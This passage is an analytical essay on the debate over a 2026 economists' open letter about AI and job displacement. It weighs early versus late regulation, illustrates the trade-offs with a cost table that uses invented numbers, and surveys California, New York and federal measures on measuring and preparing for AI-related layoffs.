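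Cochrane would wait and see. He told the Cato Institute that people can react to problems with AI "in real time if and when they occur", as they did with aviation. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, but people fixed problems as they found them, and no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. Cochrane would presumably allow a response to the first problem, but FEE would wait even longer, as Basharzad wants "clear evidence of widespread economic harm" before the government does anything.

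Aviation suits Cochrane's rule because everybody notices a crash, investigators can usually find the cause, and engineers can make the next aeroplane better. Displacement through slower hiring is much harder to notice, and economists who have studied it for more than a year still disagree about the cause. Aviation also now has roughly the system Cochrane fears for AI. The United States did wait through two decades of crashes before it began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, as his rule would recommend, but a manufacturer now needs government approval of a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it.

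*Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) describes two traditional legal approaches to new technology. Under the protective approach, which governments apply to medicines, an inventor has to show that a product is good for society before selling it. The permissive approach requires no such proof. Cochrane and Basharzad firmly favor the permissive approach, but Korinek's rule doesn't commit him to the protective one, because he can want institutions to start early without wanting AI companies to prove that every product is harmless.

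### The Collingridge dilemma

Korinek and Cochrane each stress one half of a problem that the social scientist David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city council in 1910 could have laid out its streets differently but couldn't foresee the traffic, and by the time it could see the traffic in 1960, the suburbs had already been built.

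One way to cope is to choose steps that are easy to reverse and that leave more choices for later. For example, a town that expects more traffic can buy a strip of land beside the road. The town can then widen the road without demolishing houses if the traffic comes, or sell the land if it doesn't.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI, a research institute, applied this idea to AI three months before the letter. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now but to hire experts, get better information and draft flexible legal powers, so that they can regulate competently if they have to. They argue that these preparations take years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. They also warn that laws are hard to undo once passed. Their example of a premature law is the 1992 US law on home taping, which personal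 computers soon made mostly obsolete.

Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should spend almost unlimited money on such preparation. They think even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost, because AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. But that reasoning would justify spending a fortune on a 5% chance of a tiny benefit, which isn't worth it however large the transformation. The spending would also take experts away from other tasks.

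They are also thinking mainly of national security and public safety, where a single mistake could be catastrophic. The case for early preparation is weaker for jobs, because a government can at least partly compensate people for lost wages afterwards. But their point about long preparation times still holds, because a labour ministry that starts surveying AI use after the layoffs begin will have no earlier figures for comparison.

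### McAfee's edit

Andrew McAfee refused to sign partly over timing. Brynjolfsson had invited him the week before he explained his refusal. The two have worked on the subject together for 15 years and co-founded Workhelix, which helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee wrote that he "wanted to want to" sign.

He objected most to the end of point 3, which he called a clear statement of "upstream governance". By this he meant creating incentives, guardrails and institutions to deal with a technology's effects before anyone knows what those effects are. He prefers "permissionless innovation", in which people can try new things without asking anyone first.

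His edited letter has the same three points:

1. AI "is likely to" become radically more powerful, where the original has "may".
2. AI "will bring" major gains in living standards, along with new risks, harms and disruptions, and all of these might come quickly. McAfee removed the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, since he doubts that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. He also moved the benefits ahead of the harms, because he thought AI already had enough of an image problem.
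3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand AI's economics and to build the capabilities to respond quickly. The guardrails and steering are gone.

McAfee is therefore more certain than the signatories that AI will become powerful and will do some harm, but he asks for less. He is closer to Korinek than to Cochrane on timing, because a government can't respond quickly to job losses unless it has already built the means to do so. His version is about as vague as the one he refused to sign, because he doesn't say what those means are.

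Two readers replied that legislatures are too slow for this to work. One wrote that responding later assumes institutions can still catch a system that moves faster than they can legislate. The other said that Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children for well over a decade. That was slightly overstated, since the House had just passed a set of children's safety bills, but Guggenheim reported that Senate talks with the White House on a different package seemed to have faltered.

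Legislatures can move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 Congress took only a few weeks to respond to the pandemic by adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits. It chose a flat sum partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. Congress acted fast enough, but the states lacked the kind of capability McAfee wants, which they would have had to build years earlier.

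### Measuring, preparing and restricting

A government can act in several ways, which have very different downsides. It can *measure* by collecting data on how companies use AI and what happens to their workers. It can *prepare* by setting up programmes or powers that do little until people need them, such as unemployment benefits that automatically last longer in a slump. It can also *restrict* what companies may build or how they may use it.

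In an example with invented numbers, measuring costs 1, preparing costs 10 and restricting costs 100. If large-scale displacement comes, they avoid losses of 40, 150 and 300 respectively, and if it doesn't, they avoid none. The expected net gain from each is the loss avoided multiplied by the chance of displacement, minus the cost.

| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if displacement comes | Net gain at a 10% chance | Net gain at a 40% chance | Worth doing if the chance is above |
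|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 1 | 40 | 3 | 15 | 2.5% |
| Preparing | 10 | 150 | 5 | 50 | 6.7% |
| Restricting | 100 | 300 | −70 | 20 | 33% |

If the chance of displacement is 10%, measuring and preparing are worth doing but restricting isn't, while at 40% all three are. So people who disagree widely about how likely displacement is can still agree on measuring and preparing.

The table compares only acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait, learn more and act later. Suppose that in two years it will know for certain whether displacement is coming, and that restricting then will still avoid the full loss of 300. If the chance of displacement is 40%, waiting is worth 80 (40% of the 200 left after subtracting the restriction's cost), while restricting today is worth 20. But if restricting after the delay avoids a loss of only 150, waiting is also worth 20.

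With these numbers, Cochrane is right about restricting if a late start loses less than half of the benefit, and Korinek is right if it loses more. Waiting to prepare is a mistake if it loses more than a tenth of the benefit at a 40% chance of displacement, or more than three-fifths at a 10% chance. Putting off measuring makes little sense, since that is how the government would learn what it is waiting to find out.

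The table also leaves out much of the harm a policy can do. The cost of 100 might cover the paperwork and the inspectors but not the lost benefits of AI, which Axios describes as the critics' main worry. If a restriction also protected large AI companies from competition, and these two harms added another 50, the restriction would be worth adopting only if the chance of displacement were above 50%.

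The gains from retraining, restrictions and data also cannot simply be added together. If retraining has already helped a displaced worker, a restriction has less harm left to prevent. Data helps avoid losses only if somebody acts on it.

### Data protection, nuclear power and trade with China

The critics mostly use examples to warn about the effects of restrictions. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which legislators adopted in 2016 to protect consumers. According to the essay, it led to more market concentration and "a lot of annoying pop-ups".

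The essay offers no evidence about concentration, but a study of more than 27,000 websites by the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg does. In the week after the rules took effect in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of that year, though the rules' effect lasted among advertising suppliers. An older EU law on cookies is also partly responsible for the pop-ups.

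The GDPR therefore had the kind of costs the essay describes, but it isn't an example of acting too early. The essay itself says that social media, cloud applications and online marketing were well understood by 2016. If legislators did badly with familiar technology, they may do worse with AI, which is a fair argument for caution. But it also means that waiting until a technology is familiar doesn't guarantee a good law.

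Cochrane's main example is nuclear power. He says "vague fears" shut it off for a generation, leaving expensive electricity and a climate problem. Winter and Bullock partly agree. They think overregulation arguably deprived the world of a cheap source of clean energy, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power could have prevented.

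Neither Cochrane nor Winter and Bullock show how much of the cost of nuclear power comes from regulation. In a 2020 study of five decades of American data, the engineer Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, contributed more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the increase. Regulation may have caused some of the soft costs too, for instance by forcing builders to redo work when a rule changed. So regulators probably deserve some of the blame, but Cochrane's claim that they "destroyed" nuclear power is too strong.

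The timing doesn't fit his argument well either. American reactors have needed licences since the industry began in the 1950s, and utilities ordered most of them under that system. The rules were already getting stricter in the 1970s, but governments tightened them further after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Germany closed its last reactors under a plan it adopted after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In those cases governments were responding to visible problems, as Cochrane recommends, and he thinks they overreacted. Winter and Bullock would expect this, because they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to regulate harshly or incompetently once it feels it has to.

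They also point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, although detailed rules for them would have been foolish before anyone was developing them. They conclude that AI with major military uses will need some regulation, but this gives a government little guidance on software that replaces bookkeepers.

Trade with China is a better test of waiting when the harm is to jobs. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* cites it as a case where policymakers failed to manage the effects on workers. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In 2013, the economists David Autor (who later signed the letter), David Dorn and Gordon Hanson published their best-known study of the damage to American manufacturing areas. A government that followed FEE's rule might have waited for a study like that, and by then many of the factories had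 been closed for years. The national unemployment rate wouldn't have revealed the harm, since it was low in 2006 despite the loss of millions of factory jobs.

But the example of trade with China supports preparing more than restricting. The Mint article says that this trade lowered prices and created new service jobs on balance, so blocking it would have meant losing those benefits. The article recommends steps that would help in several possible futures, starting with more money for community colleges, which could retrain people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

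### What governments have done

Most government action on AI and jobs that has gone beyond a proposal has been measurement, and much of it began before the letter.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's executive order on AI and jobs on 21 May 2026, almost eight weeks before the letter. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), he told state agencies to look for early signs of disruption, improve job training, and review policies such as severance pay and worker ownership. He also asked for recommendations on changing incentives so that companies develop AI for the public good, which is close to what the signatories later called steering. The National Law Review noted that the order placed no compliance duties on employers. Cochrane's attack on worker-owned companies and subsidised employment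 therefore targeted ideas that officials were only considering.

Officials carried out parts of the order quickly. Akin's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* says that they had 90 days to launch a dashboard using unemployment insurance data. They launched it after five weeks, on 25 June. Padilla's *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* reported that it showed no statewide rise in claims from workers in highly exposed occupations. But EIN Presswire's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* mentions increases that a single statewide total would have hidden, among college graduates in such occupations and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

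On 30 September, Newsom signed several laws on AI at work. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that employers may no longer rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, and must disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. The disclosure rule is a way to measure layoffs caused by AI, while the dismissal rule mildly restricts how employers use it. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the state's federation of labour unions, said the new laws would begin to "put guardrails on AI at work". Newsom signed them after the letter was published, but the layoff bill, SB 951, had already passed the state Senate by early June.

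A New York bill would also require employers to report how AI affects their workforce. In August, supporters were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

On 29 July, 16 days after the letter, a US Senate subcommittee discussed how to improve labour data. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI to federal surveys, create a research hub in the Labor Department and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Better measurement can also appeal to people who are wary of regulation. Liya Palagashvili, of the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, told the senators that measurement should be "resilient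 across several possible futures" and suggested adding workers' occupations to the wage records that employers already file.

The Federal Reserve has a three-person task force on AI, jobs and productivity that can only make recommendations. Its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford at the Anthropic Institute. FedScoop's *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed’s AI task force* reported that Democratic senators objected to the members' financial ties to the AI industry and asked the Fed to add people who could speak for workers.

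Other members of Congress have proposed more direct help for workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* lists the main bills, which appear in the table with the other measures.

| Measure | First step | Kind | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Warner and Hawley) | 2025 | Measuring | House version, July 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | Measuring | Senate hearing, 29 July 2026 |
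| California's order on AI and jobs | 21 May 2026 | Measuring and preparing | Dashboard, 25 June |
| California's layoff disclosure law | Passed by the state Senate before 9 June 2026 | Measuring | Signed 30 September |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar and others) | August 2026 | Preparing, paid for by a tax on AI use | |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | September 2026 | Preparing, paid for by taxes on the AI industry | |
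| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | October 2026 | Preparing | |

Senator Ron Wyden's bill combines Korinek's rule with Cochrane's. Congress would pass the law now, but it would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, double the usual maximum, only if unemployment reached 8.5%. The extension would cost little if the letter's warning proved wrong. Its weakness is that displacement on the scale of the losses in American manufacturing might not push unemployment that high. The bill also offers retraining to workers displaced by AI.

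The current Congress is in its last three weeks, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026), and supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that fail to pass. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which partly vindicates the senior Democrats who told Guggenheim in July that it made sense to wait. Yet Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of federal AI policy is still unclear and that states may move faster.

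The available evidence doesn't show that the letter led to any of these measures. Those in the table's first four rows were under way before 13 July. The last three bills came afterwards, but Representative Greg Casar had already proposed a tax on tokens, and CBS News connects the bills with warnings from Dario Amodei and Bill Gates, not with the letter. Public opinion is probably a stronger influence. In an October poll cited by CBS News, nearly 80% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI. Lau and colleagues mention an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The letter may have added to that concern, but so did much other news.

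### The organisers and signatories since July

The organisers don't seem to have followed the letter with a policy programme. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues published new data on young workers in August, continuing a project that began before the letter.

In October, Gabriel Unger, an economist at Brynjolfsson's lab, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explored steering further in the essay *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They argue that too much AI research aims to automate human work completely. They sketch research directions for systems that collaborate with people and propose a "bottom-up, market-driven approach" to steering. This would avoid some of the critics' objections, because researchers and companies could try such designs without an official deciding which AI is good for workers.

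The most specific proposals with a clear link to the letter came from Acemoglu. Ekonomim's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı* reports that he mentioned his support for the letter in his August article in *Nature* and called for independent AI institutions, a legal framework for markets in data and changes to the tax system. He had been calling for tax changes long before he signed the letter.
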